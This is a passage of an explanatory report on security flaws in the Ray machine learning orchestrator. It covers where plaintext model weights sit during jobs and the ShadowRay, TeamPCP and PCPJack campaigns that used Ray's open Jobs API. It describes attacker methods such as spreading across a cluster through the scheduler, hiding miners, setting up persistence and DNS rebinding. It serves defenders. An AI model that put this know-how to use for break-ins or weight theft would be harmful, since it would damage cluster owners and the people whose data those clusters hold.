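# Exposed Ray clusters and the privileges of machine learning job orchestrators

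## What does a machine learning job orchestrator do, and where are the weights while it works?

A machine learning job orchestrator is software that decides which programs run on which machines in a cluster (a group of networked computers), then starts, monitors and stops them. A user submits a program, called a job, and states what it needs, such as sixteen graphics processors. The orchestrator's scheduler picks machines with enough free capacity. The services that accept these requests and send instructions to the machines are called the control plane. Ray, Kubernetes and Slurm all do this work, in different ways. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python and AI programs over many machines. From September 2023, attackers used its job interface, which had no login, to run their own code on clusters they could reach from the internet.

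Such clusters are worth attacking for the hardware alone, but they also hold models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and for practical purposes they are the model. Someone who copies plaintext weights, which are unencrypted and directly usable, can run the model without the owner's involvement.

Large models need clusters because they take up so much memory. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 GB. In one example in *Multinode Training*, Wu and Su request accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips) with 80 GB each. Training takes several times more memory than the weights alone, since the machines must also hold a gradient for every parameter and, with the common Adam optimizer, two running averages per parameter. Serving takes less. A machine with eight such chips can hold the 70-billion-parameter model, and the operator needs a cluster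 only to answer many users at once. At a trillion parameters, the weights alone take up 2,000 GB, which requires four of those machines. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, the report that disclosed the attacks, makes the same point about GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published that model's size.

The orchestrator also has to keep all these chips busy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a second model scores them, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the first model. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation*, which describes an open-source framework for this kind of training, attributes about 80% of the running time to writing the answers. A run involves up to four models plus separate engines for fast text generation, and if each had its own chips, most would stand idle most of the time.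 OpenRLHF uses Ray to decide which chips each model and engine runs on, and when.

### The path of a Ray job

*Ray* (2017), the paper that introduced the system, divides work into tasks and actors. A task is a single function call that Ray runs in another process, possibly on another machine. An actor is a process that keeps its state between calls, which suits training because the model has to stay in memory between steps.

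A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes, as Ray's *Key Concepts* page lays out. The head node runs the control plane:

- the Global Control Service, which stores the cluster's records, such as which machines belong to it and where each actor runs;
- the autoscaler, which adds and removes worker nodes as demand changes;
- the dashboard, a web interface with metrics and logs for people who need to see what the cluster is doing;
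- the job server behind the Jobs API, the web interface through which Ray accepts jobs. It shares the dashboard's port, 8265 by default.

Every machine, including the head node, also runs a background program called a raylet, which schedules work locally and manages stored data. Each machine also has worker processes, which run users' code. By default, Ray can run users' code on the head node too, though its maintainers advise against this on large clusters. Ray can run under another orchestrator. On Kubernetes, each Ray node is a pod (Kubernetes' unit for one or more containers), and Wu and Su also give a script that starts a Ray cluster inside a Slurm job.

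Their guide is for verl, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning. The user starts Ray on two machines with eight accelerators each, then runs `ray job submit` with the address of port 8265 and the training command, `python3 -m verl.trainer.main_ppo`.

According to Ray's overview of jobs, that submission consists of an entrypoint, which is the command to run, and a runtime environment, which lists the files and packages that the command needs. If the user names a working directory, the client packs it into an archive and uploads it, as the log in godaai's *Ray Job* tutorial shows. The command-line tool sends an ordinary web request to the job server on the head node, and any program that can reach the port can send the same request. The example in Ray's reference for this interface submits `echo hello`, a shell command rather than Python.

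The cluster then starts the entrypoint as a process called the driver. From this point the user's laptop no longer matters: the job runs to completion or failure whether or not the submitter stays connected. (By default the command-line tool does wait and print the job's logs, but that is a convenience.)

The driver is a normal Python program until it calls a function that its author has marked as remote. Ray's *Task Lifecycle* page describes what follows:

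1. Ray converts the function to bytes with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects, and saves the bytes in the Global Control Service.
2. The driver's process sends a raylet a request for a worker. It chooses either the raylet on its own machine or one close to the data that the task needs.
3. The raylet grants a lease on a worker process, or replies with the address of another raylet, where the driver's process tries again.
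4. The driver's process sends the task directly to the leased worker. The worker fetches the function's bytes, rebuilds the function and its arguments, and runs it.
5. A small result comes back in the reply. The worker puts a large one in the object store, a region of shared memory on its machine, and the driver receives a reference with which it can fetch the data later.

Ray's designers spread the scheduler over the machines because a central one would have been too slow, so the head node does not approve each placement in this sequence. Step 4 carries a risk because a pickle file can contain instructions that Python executes while loading it. A worker that rebuilds a function from bytes can therefore run code chosen by whoever supplied the bytes, even before it calls the function.

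Training runs rely on actors more than on single tasks. In verl, one controller process directs groups of long-lived workers, each on its own accelerator. verl's developers advise keeping that controller off the head node, which usually has little memory to spare.

Users can also reach the cluster through Ray Client, which connects an interactive Python session on a laptop to port 10001 of the head node so that they can try out code line by line. Ray's maintainers recommend the Jobs API for machine learning work, partly because Ray Client ends the workload if the connection drops for more than 30 seconds. The choice between them makes little difference to security. According to Ray's *Security* page, the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client all give complete access to the cluster and its underlying computing resources, and Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it".

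### Where plaintext weights sit during a job

Operators can encrypt weights on disk or in transit across a network. But in an ordinary cluster the processor computes on unencrypted numbers, so something has to decrypt the weights before the job can use them. The easiest way to find where the decrypted weights sit is to follow them through a run.

A job usually begins by copying an existing model to the machine. Wu and Su's Slurm script downloads a public model, one of Alibaba's Qwen series, into a cache in the user's home directory. The worker process reads the files into host memory (the machine's main memory), then copies the weights to the accelerator.

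The share of the model that each accelerator holds depends on the training method. Every worker has a full copy in plain data-parallel training but only a slice in sharded training, where 140 GB of weights split over sixteen chips is a little under 9 GB per chip. The weights also move during training. After each training step, OpenRLHF sends the updated weights from the training processes to the text-generation engines, either over NCCL, a communication library for accelerators, or by direct memory sharing when both are on one machine.

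Host memory can hold weights in two places, the worker's heap and the object store. The heap is the private memory of the worker's process. Weights pass through it during loading, and some set-ups keep them there. For example, Wu and Su's script moves the reference model, an unchanged copy that the training compares against, from the accelerators to the heap to save accelerator memory. Ray's *Memory Management* page gives the object store's default size as 30% of the machine's available memory, up to 200 GB, so the 140 GB model would fit on a machine with about 470 GB available. Weights get into the object store only if the program puts them there, for example by returning them from a task. Other workers on the same machine can then read them without making a copy.

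By default, Ray also automatically starts writing objects to local disk when the object store is 80% full, in a process that Ray's *Object Spilling* page describes. For each object, the file contains a 24-byte header, some metadata, and the object's data, and the format has no encryption step. Ray records the file's location so that any machine in the cluster can retrieve the object. A programmer who never saved the weights to a file may therefore still have a readable copy on disk.

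Training jobs also save the weights deliberately in checkpoints, which are snapshots of the training state that let engineers resume a run after a crash. In Ray's *Saving and Loading Checkpoints* guide, the worker writes the checkpoint to a temporary local directory, uploads it to persistent storage and then deletes the local copy. In sharded training, each worker uploads its own slice of the checkpoint, and the slices are stored together. Ray Train, Ray's training library, keeps all checkpoints unless the user sets a limit.

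The lasting storage is normally a cloud bucket or a shared filesystem. Ray's *Configuring Persistent Storage* guide requires that every worker can write to the same location, and tells operators to give all machines in the cluster access to it. In practice, the machines often share one account. Ray's example for Google's cloud runs four workers, and all the Ray nodes use the same service account (an identity for programs).

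| Place | Weights there during a job | Can the job's worker process read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Full copy or one shard | Yes, on the accelerator it uses |
| Host memory, worker's heap | Weights during loading or saving, or parked there to save accelerator memory | Yes, its own |
| Host memory, object store | Whatever the program stored as Ray objects | Yes, and it can fetch objects from other machines through a reference |
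| Local disk | Downloaded model, temporary checkpoints, overflow from the object store | Usually, since Ray or the worker itself wrote the files |
| Checkpoint storage | All shards of every checkpoint kept | Usually: it must write there, and needs to read in order to resume a run |

The last row matters most for theft. A worker in a sharded run may have only a sixteenth of the model in its accelerator, but its storage account gives it access to all sixteen parts, and the files remain after the cluster shuts down. This access is not a programming error, because a worker must be able to read its weights to train them, at least with ordinary hardware and software. The services on the head node don't need the weights to do their job, but they start the processes that need them.

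### Authentication, authorization and isolation

Authentication checks who is making a request, authorization determines what that party may do, and isolation keeps programs on shared machines out of one another's memory, files and credentials. People often confuse the first two, as Oligo Security does when it describes the flaw in the Jobs API as a lack of authorization. Exposed clusters lacked both, since anonymous visitors did not have to log in and no rules restricted what they could do.

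A system can have one of these without the others, as Ray does. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered token authentication, in which every node and client presents the same secret string. Ray's *Token Authentication* page lists it as off by default. When it is on, nobody can submit a job without the string. But everyone uses the same string, so Ray cannot tell one engineer from another or give them different permissions, such as letting one read logs and another start training runs. The maintainers say that Ray has no access controls for the developers who use a cluster.

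Ray does not try to isolate jobs from each other. Its maintainers advise running separate clusters for work that has to stay separate, and enforcing security outside Ray. A newcomer could mistake some of Ray's features for isolation. A Ray namespace groups jobs and named actors, but its purpose is to prevent name clashes. A task's memory request helps the scheduler choose a machine, but does not limit how much memory the task then uses.

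Containers, which package a program with its own view of the filesystem, can supply some of the missing isolation, but only if the operator configures them to do so. Wu and Su's Slurm script runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which lifts most of the usual restrictions, and gives them access to the user's home directory and SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines). This is convenient for research on a trusted cluster, but it also lets a job read much more than its own files.

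### Who uses Ray

The firmest evidence comes from software that needs Ray to run. OpenRLHF is one example. It generates text with vLLM, whose developers call OpenRLHF the first open-source RLHF framework built on Ray and vLLM together. verl's guide to training on several machines also begins by starting a Ray cluster. The project's list of adopters and contributors includes ByteDance, Alibaba's Qwen team, Microsoft Research, Amazon and NVIDIA's research arm. All of them develop language models, but the list does not link any of them to a particular model. Google Cloud's *Develop an application on the Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows customers how to submit work to Ray clusters through Ray Client or the Jobs API. The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group publishes a reference for its own version of the Jobs API, *Ray Jobs API (4.0.0)*.

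The evidence for the better-known companies is weaker. Oligo Security lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as production users on the word of Anyscale, which maintains Ray and sells services around it. Oligo gives no details of their set-ups. A company could also use Ray while keeping it well away from its most valuable models.

The frontier laboratories have not published how they currently configure the orchestrators on the machines that hold their best models. Outsiders do not know who at OpenAI or Anthropic may submit a job to those machines, which account the job runs under, or whether that account can read a complete set of weights. The laboratories may have heavily modified public software or written their own. Claims about their exposure are therefore inferences from how public systems work.

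## What happened to the exposed Ray clusters?

Attackers took over Ray clusters in two campaigns, ShadowRay and ShadowRay 2.0. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, named the campaigns and documented them in March 2024 and November 2025. Both times the attackers got in through the Jobs API, which had no login, a flaw cataloged as CVE-2023-48022. The US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, still carries the label "disputed" because Anyscale considers the missing login a design decision. Other companies have since found malicious programs written to attack Ray, but nearly everything public about the victims comes from Oligo.

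### ShadowRay, September 2023 to March 2024

Ray's dashboard shows the history and output of submitted jobs, and any visitor can read it on a cluster without a login. Oligo Security's researchers found the attackers' commands there and also examined the programs running on the machines. The command that starts a cryptocurrency miner usually includes the attacker's username and password, so the researchers could look up one of the accounts on a public leaderboard.

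The first miner Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, but the attacks had begun earlier. Internet scanning records showed that the address involved had accepted connections since 5 September 2023, and the oldest reverse shell in the job histories had the same date. A reverse shell is a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, who can then type commands on it. It is better evidence of a break-in than an open port, which shows only that something was listening. The first known break-in therefore came more than two months before the flaw became public in November 2023. Even so, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Oligo did not class the flaw as a zero-day, meaning one that attackers exploit before the maintainers know about it.

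Oligo described the victims by industry and named none of them. They included medical companies, video analytics companies, universities and businesses in biopharma and cryptocurrency. Many of their clusters ran with root privileges, which means full control of the machine. On them the researchers found:

- password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to recover by guessing;
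- logins for production databases, enough to copy a whole database and, on some machines, to alter or encrypt it;
- private SSH keys, which could open other machines built from the same template;
- access to accounts with cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft;
- access to the Kubernetes control plane, in one case through a KubeRay operator (the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes) with administrator rights;
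- tokens for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, the messaging service Slack and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models.

Oligo has direct evidence of theft for only one item on that list, the password hashes. The job histories show that attackers printed the password file several times. The other secrets were on machines the attackers controlled, often in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) or in the history of typed commands. Anyone with root access could read them, and a sensible owner would replace them all. But Oligo doesn't show that any attacker copied a database.

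An attacker could have used the Hugging Face tokens to harm people who had never used Ray. The tokens gave access to private repositories and let the holder replace existing models with tampered ones that others might download. Oligo reports no case of this either.

The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency, which means running long calculations in return for coins. Mining is more profitable when someone else pays for the hardware and electricity. The researchers found several mining programs, some of which ran entirely in memory without leaving a file on disk. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216, in the top 5%, in its mining pool, a group whose members combine their computing power and share the proceeds. Oligo does not estimate how much money the account made. The attackers also opened reverse shells so that they could return, and tried to gain root access where they lacked it,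 using a publicly available script that none of the 59 antivirus engines on the VirusTotal scanning service flagged.

An Anyscale spokesperson said that, to the company's knowledge, no Anyscale customers had reported malicious activity that could relate to the flaw. TechTarget put this more broadly in its subheading, writing that the company said it had received no reports of exploitation. The clusters that Anyscale hosts for customers have a login, so we can learn little from this about people who run the free version themselves. Anyscale acknowledged in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, published the day after Oligo's report, that Oligo had contacted it about attacks on misconfigured open-source clusters.

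With that update, Anyscale released a program that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's Ray ports. The program doesn't add a login, although TechTarget called it an authentication tool. Anyscale also warned that a cluster that passes the test may still be exposed, because a firewall may forward another external port to Ray.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo's researchers returned to Ray after noticing it in some of their customers' systems, and in early November 2025 they found a new wave of attacks. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attribute the campaign to new attackers who went by the name IronErn440, and think it could have been active since September 2024. SecurityWeek gives that date as fact in *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign*.

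The attackers first searched for clusters that would run their jobs by sending a small job to many addresses. Any machine that ran the job tried to contact a web address that the attackers were monitoring. If it succeeded, the attackers knew that its job interface was open and that it could connect to the internet, both of which they needed. They collected the replies through Interactsh, a free service for security testers that the ShadowRay attackers had also used.

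The attackers then submitted larger jobs to the clusters that had replied. These jobs identified the operating system and the user, searched for Amazon credentials and counted processor cores. Some versions looked for machines with at least four cores, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. When a job failed, the attackers could read the error message in Ray's logs, as any user could, and they corrected the next version. Lumelsky and Elbaz infer from the comments and superfluous documentation in the code that a language model wrote much of it. This inference is based on style, but it is believable.

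Once the attackers were on one machine, they could reach the rest of the cluster without the new vulnerability or stolen password that an intruder on an ordinary network needs for each machine. A Ray program can get a list of the cluster's machines and have the scheduler run a task on a particular one. The attackers' job got this list and sent every live machine on it the same task, which downloaded and ran their script. One of the clusters they took over had more than a thousand active nodes.

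Another job queried Ray for the cluster's total number of processors and accelerators, then reserved 60% of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the attackers chose 60% to avoid attention. The limit can't have hidden the activity very well, because they also show clusters running at 99% or 100% of processor capacity. On the cluster with more than a thousand nodes, about 60% of the machines were running at full capacity.

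The attackers favored clusters with NVIDIA's A100 accelerators, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. They hid the mining by giving their programs the names of ordinary Linux processes and encrypting the traffic to the mining pool so that it looked like normal web traffic. In one case the dashboard showed 0% accelerator use while 23.9 GB of accelerator memory was in use. Lumelsky and Elbaz explain that Ray's usage figure missed the miner because it ran as a separate process started by the Ray job.

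To keep their access, the attackers set up a scheduled task that downloaded and ran their latest script every 15 minutes. They installed background services, changed the file that runs when a user opens a command line, and added their own SSH key to the root account. They also opened reverse shells, one of which had been open for 22 hours when the researchers saw it. Once in place, none of this depends on the Jobs API, so closing port 8265 would have blocked new jobs but would not have removed an attacker who was already on the machine.

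The scheduled task fetched its script from GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. The attackers could update their software on every victim by editing one file. The repository kept a public history of their changes, and the researchers compared the versions from 2 and 4 November. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers were using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours, so quickly that Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the process was automated. The campaign was still running when their report came out the next day.

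IronErn440 competed with other groups for these machines. Its scripts stopped their miners and blocked connections to their mining pools. The scripts looked for known mining programs and for any process that used more than 25% of a processor, as much legitimate machine learning work does. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the competing groups often shut down the owners' jobs. After the move to GitHub, the attackers' account reached first place in a new pool of just over 100 miners.

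The attackers also used infected clusters to find new victims by sending test jobs to other Ray dashboards, much as a computer worm spreads. Some clusters ran a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with connections. The tool targeted a port that mining pools commonly use, so the attackers may have been aiming at rivals. They also searched job settings and configuration files and took the login for a production application's MySQL database, and the login gave them full control of the database.

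### TeamPCP and PCPJack

Later groups attacked Ray along with other systems. Morag (2026), in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, a study for the security company Flare, reconstructs a campaign from December 2025 in which a group called TeamPCP targeted Docker (software that runs containers), Kubernetes, Redis databases, web applications and Ray. One of the group's scripts scans blocks of internet addresses for open Docker and Ray ports, then starts a container where it finds Docker and submits a job where it finds Ray.

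This study doesn't show how many Ray clusters TeamPCP took over. Morag identified 185 compromised servers, but they came from the Docker part of the campaign. The study also cites other researchers' estimate of at least 60,000 servers for the whole operation.

TeamPCP may be connected to ShadowRay 2.0. The address of TeamPCP's main server appeared on 182 of those 185 machines, and Lumelsky and Elbaz had listed the same address in November 2025 as a source of malicious files on Ray clusters. The two operations could share members, or only a server. The address could also have belonged to one of IronErn440's rivals, since many groups were fighting over the same machines.

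In April 2026, researchers found PCPJack, a program that deletes TeamPCP's tools from a machine and takes their place. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* attributes no mining to the program, which is unusual for attacks on cloud systems. The program collects cloud and SSH keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A second set of tools on the same server also looks for OpenAI and Anthropic keys. PCPJack spreads to Ray clusters by submitting a job that gathers credentials and installs the program.

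PCPJack searches for Ray's port inside a victim's network as well as on the internet, so a cluster that no outsider can reach may still receive a malicious job from an infected machine on the same network. Ray's maintainers sensibly tell users to run it on a controlled network, but that protection depends on the security of every machine there. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in August 2026 that attackers were also exploiting a separate flaw that gave them a way in through developers' browsers.

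### How many clusters, and what were they worth?

Oligo wrote in March 2024 that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers. Two days later, Censys, a company that scans the internet for open services, reported finding 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024).

The counts of hundreds of clusters and thousands of servers could both be right, because a cluster usually has one dashboard and many machines behind it. TechTarget quotes Oligo's researchers as having seen around 500 exposed addresses, which might represent hundreds of organizations. Oligo's report also mentions "hundreds of compromised clusters". If each had ten machines, that would make thousands of servers. Oligo doesn't explain whether it counted this way, but this interpretation fits the figures best.

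Censys could not determine which versions of Ray the hosts it counted were running, and its scan did not test whether anyone had broken in. It reported a login page on 77% of the hosts. Ray had no login at the time, so these pages presumably belonged to other software on the same host or to a proxy that the operator had put in front of Ray. If they were proxies, far fewer than 315 dashboards were open to everyone.

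The counts for 2025 are much larger. Lumelsky and Elbaz give "over 200,000" exposed servers in one place and "more than 230,000" in another, based on data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. For comparison, Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) counts addresses that expose any of 43 AI tools.

| Date | Source | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo Security | Compromised servers | Thousands |
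| March 2024 | Oligo Security | Compromised clusters | Hundreds |
| March 2024 | Oligo's researchers, quoted by TechTarget | Exposed addresses | About 500 |
| March 2024 | Censys | Hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard | 315 |
| October 2025 | Censys | Addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools | About 183,000 |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Exposed Ray servers, some of them honeypots | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 |
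| Mid-2026 | Censys | Addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools | Over 294,000 |

Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the exposed servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but don't estimate the share. It could be large, since the publicity around ShadowRay gave researchers a reason to set up fake Ray servers. Another reason for some doubt is that Oligo's figure for Ray alone is higher than the Censys figure for 43 tools a month earlier, though the preview does not list all 43 and Ray may not be one of them.

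The figures also don't give a reliable growth rate. A chart caption in Lumelsky and Elbaz's report gives a tenfold rise since the first campaign. That would mean about 20,000 exposed servers in 2024, but Oligo's researchers had spoken of around 500 addresses. Exposure probably grew a lot between 2024 and 2025, but nobody has measured it twice using the same method.

Some accounts describe exposed servers as compromised. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* reports that the campaign compromised over 200,000 servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that many exposed servers belonged to startups and research laboratories, but SecurityWeek's version says many such servers "have been compromised". The Oligo researchers confirmed only "a portion" of the total as vulnerable or compromised and gave no number. Morag and SentinelOne do not count Ray victims either, and the Censys preview has no separate figure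 for Ray, so the size of the problem in 2026 is unknown.

In 2024, Oligo estimated that the computing power attackers might have compromised was worth almost a billion dollars, based on the clusters it had observed in a few weeks. The only unit price in its report is $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour, which was the highest it found for a machine with accelerators on Amazon's cloud. At this rate, a billion dollars would rent about 1,160 machines for a year.

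Hundreds of clusters could contain 1,160 machines, but they are unlikely to contain 1,160 of the most expensive kind. Oligo's picture of one compromised machine shows NVIDIA A6000 accelerators, which are much cheaper. Lumelsky and Elbaz's own prices from 2025 are also far lower. They value the cluster with more than a thousand nodes at $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most about $4,000 per machine. At that price, it would take 250,000 machines to reach a billion dollars. In any case, the estimate is the list price of a year's rental. Oligo did not measure the owners' losses, which were the capacity the miners used while they ran and the cost of cleaning up afterwards.

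### Did anyone steal a model?

Oligo's two reports contain no confirmed case of an attacker copying a model's weights. In 2024, Oligo said that an attacker who compromised a production system could steal a model, tamper with it during training, or change its answers to users.

The 2025 evidence comes closer. On some compromised machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz found companies' own models, including a pickle file with the weights of one built in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. These were plaintext weights on machines that attackers controlled. Another server was connected to a shared network folder with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets, apparently several years of a company's work. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers "could steal" the models, whereas they state outright that attackers exfiltrated the MySQL credentials. The wording is probably deliberate.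 (They are less careful about the archive's size, which they put at petabytes once unpacked. That would require compression of more than 4,000 to 1, and trained weights barely compress at all.)

Wiz, a cloud security company, says in its summary of the campaign that the attackers also exfiltrated proprietary models and datasets. Wiz offers no evidence of its own for this, and Oligo's findings don't support it.

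The public catalogs of attacks do not support it either. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps two: ATLAS for attacks on AI systems and ATT&CK for attacks in general. It announced the ATLAS case in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) as "ShadowRay AI Infrastructure Data Leak". The ATT&CK entry, MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), lists ten techniques, including mining and the theft of password hashes, but not model theft. The entry covers only the first campaign, and it is still at version 1.0 in MITRE's *ShadowRay (C0045)*, a data file from a 2026 edition of the catalog.

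Neither catalog independently confirms what happened. MITRE cites only Oligo's 2024 report in the ATT&CK entry, and the ATLAS case, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, also credits Oligo with the discovery. It is therefore a little circular for Lumelsky and Elbaz to then cite the ATT&CK entry as a sign that the security community takes the flaw seriously.

The attackers could have taken models. Copying 240 GB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about half an hour, and they kept a reverse shell open for 22 hours, though not necessarily on that server. Oligo might not have noticed the theft, because its researchers relied heavily on job histories, and commands typed into a reverse shell do not go through the Jobs API. Network traffic records might reveal a large transfer, but Oligo presents none from the victims.

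Still, these attackers don't seem to have been looking for models. Mining pays at once and credentials are easy to sell, while a small company's custom model has few buyers. Morag counted 19 archives in TeamPCP's leaks, with about 27 GB of stolen personal and business records such as names, identity numbers and CVs. PCPJack searches for keys, passwords and wallets, and SentinelOne mentions no search for model files.

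Oligo's 2024 findings are hard to generalize from because most of the clusters it identified already had miners or reverse shells on them. An intruder who came for one particular model would have had no reason to install a miner and could have deleted the job from the history before leaving, so Oligo's sample is least likely to include break-ins of that kind.

The stolen credentials could also allow thefts that leave no trace on the cluster. A cloud key taken from a Ray cluster may open the storage where the company keeps its checkpoints, and whoever holds the key can download them weeks later from a different machine. The storage provider's access logs might record the download, but only if the owner had turned them on.

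## Why did Ray have no login, and was that a vulnerability?

Ray had no login because its maintainers assumed that anyone who could reach a cluster was allowed to run code on it. Anyscale still defends this as a design decision. The researchers who reported the missing login in 2023 think a service that runs any code it receives should check who sent it.

Bishop Fox (2023), a company that tests other companies' security, contacted Anyscale about the problem on 28 August 2023, eight days before the first known break-in, and published its findings on 27 November. Over the same period, a researcher named Bryce Bearchell reported the problem twice through huntr, a site where the security company Protect AI collects flaws in AI software. Neither report led to action, because Anyscale maintained that Ray was working as intended. On 16 November, Protect AI published a ready-made attack for Metasploit,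 a popular toolkit for testing and breaking into systems, but did not call the missing login a vulnerability. The flaw was added to the public catalog twelve days later.

### Anyscale's case

Anyscale replied to Bishop Fox within three days. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) covers five reported flaws. The company had fixed four of them but called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because Ray's purpose is to run arbitrary code on remote machines. One of the bugs let a visitor run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address. This gave visitors no new power, because anyone who can send the dashboard a request can also run the same code through the Jobs API.

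Bishop Fox's tests support this. Its researchers found another bug that made the dashboard return any file its account could read, and they used it to fetch the machine's list of user accounts. They got the same list by submitting a job, `cat /etc/passwd`, and reading the job's log. Fixing the file-reading bug therefore does little for an operator who leaves job submission open.

This reasoning works for people who are supposed to submit jobs, but it doesn't explain why a stranger can submit one. Anyscale says that the operator has to keep strangers out and that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. A firewall or private network controls access, and Ray accepts jobs from anyone who gets through.

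Ray's security page splits the resulting security work between two groups. Platform providers supply the machines and have to control the network around them. Developers write the programs and have to remember that Ray runs any code it is given, whether that code runs an experiment or installs a rootkit (software that hides an intruder). The split makes sense in a company with an infrastructure team. A researcher who rents a few machines for a week has both roles, and may not know that the platform provider role exists.

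Anyscale had also considered adding a login as an extra precaution. It held back because it feared that users would trust the login too much and neglect the network, which would leave them with only "the facade of security". The worry has some basis, since people do put services on the internet because they assume that a password is enough. But the owners of hundreds of clusters were careless about their networks even without a login, which weakens the argument.

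Oligo Security attributes a more ordinary reason to Anyscale: the missing check was technical debt, or work that developers have put off, and adding it would be complicated and might break existing programs. Both reasons could be true, but the second explains the delay better, because Anyscale had already conceded in November 2023 that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised a login in a future release. Users waited almost two years for it, and both ShadowRay campaigns began before it arrived.

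### What users knew

Bishop Fox reports that Anyscale responded to its advisory by adding warnings to Ray's documentation about exposing its services. Anyone who set up a cluster before then, including the first victims, did so without those warnings, although the documentation may have contained milder ones. Bishop Fox's original advice was stricter than Anyscale's, telling users to keep Ray's services off local networks as well as the internet.

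Industry experts whom Oligo asked about the Jobs API had not heard of it or of the CVE. Oligo doesn't say how many it asked, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it is easy to believe. Someone who installs Ray to train a model sees the dashboard as a page of graphs and logs, and may not realize that the same port accepts commands. Neil Carpenter of the cloud security company Orca complained to VentureBeat that some critical components had no protection except "a note on the last page of the documentation".

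Oligo's better argument is that operators could expose the job interface without choosing to. Many people set up a cluster by copying a published configuration, and Oligo found that many of these configurations made the dashboard reachable from other machines.

### Which addresses does the dashboard listen on?

If a program listens for network connections on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost or loopback, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through all of the machine's network interfaces. Computers on the internet may then be able to connect too, depending on the firewall and on whether the machine has a public address.

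Ray's *Cluster Management CLI*, the reference for the commands that start a cluster, gives localhost as the dashboard's default address. Oligo was therefore wrong to write in March 2024 that the dashboard "always binds on 0.0.0.0". A copy of the reference from the following month gives the default as 127.0.0.1, which is localhost. Oligo's own list of precautions also tells readers not to bind to 0.0.0.0 for convenience, which would be odd advice if Ray gave them no choice.

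But Ray's own documentation helps explain the mistake. According to an April 2024 copy of the dashboard setup page that Oligo cites, users who start Ray in a Docker container must set the dashboard's address, and the example uses 0.0.0.0. The instruction makes sense because localhost inside a container means the container itself, so a dashboard that listens only there can't be reached even from the machine running the container. Ray's configuration guide for Kubernetes also recommends 0.0.0.0 for most uses. Containers are a common way to run Ray, so many users have given up the safe default by following the instructions.

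This alone does not put the dashboard on the internet. On Kubernetes, the KubeRay operator creates a network name for the head node's ports, and in Ray's sample configuration only programs inside the same Kubernetes cluster can use it. Opening it to outsiders takes a further step, such as adding an ingress, a rule that lets traffic in. Ray's dashboard guide warns that the ingress must admit only trusted sources, and that a proxy in front of the dashboard must do the access checks that the dashboard does not. An operator therefore has to make two choices to expose a cluster to the world, and Ray's maintainers recommend the first but warn against the second.

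Ray's other ports can be exposed even if the dashboard listens only on localhost. Bishop Fox also ran commands through Ray Client on port 10001, and Bearchell found another open interface on port 52365. Ray's list of start options includes a port for Ray Client but no separate listening address, so operators need firewall rules to restrict access to that port.

After Oligo's 2024 report, Anyscale released the Open Ports Checker to help operators check for exposed ports. The user runs a script on the head node, and ideally on every worker node too. The script collects the ports that Ray is using and sends the list to an Anyscale server, which tries to connect to each port at the address the list came from. If nothing answers, the script prints "OK". Otherwise, it prints a warning.

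Neither result is conclusive. An "OK" can miss a forwarded port, as Anyscale warned. A warning means that something answered, but the server doesn't check whether it was Ray or whether it asked for a password. The test also looks at the cluster from the internet, so "OK" tells the operator nothing about who can connect from inside the same private network. (Users can run their own copy of the server there, but few are likely to go to the trouble.)

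### Is a private network enough?

Anyscale's argument depends on the network being private. If an attacker can send requests to Ray without breaking into that network, relying only on security "outside the cluster" is a poor defense. PCPJack reaches Ray by first infecting another machine on the network. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw in all versions of Ray before 2.52.0, let attackers skip that step if a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious web page.

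The laptop's browser can connect to port 8265 on localhost, as any program on the laptop can. Browsers normally stop web pages from abusing this with the same-origin policy, which lets a page's script communicate freely only with the site that the page came from. The attack uses a technique called DNS rebinding to get around the policy. DNS is the system that translates the names of websites into numerical addresses, and in outline the attack goes like this:

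1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's site, or a page that carries the attacker's advertisement. The browser looks up the site's address and loads a script from it.
2. The attacker owns the site's name and so controls the answer to any lookup. The attacker changes the answer to 127.0.0.1.
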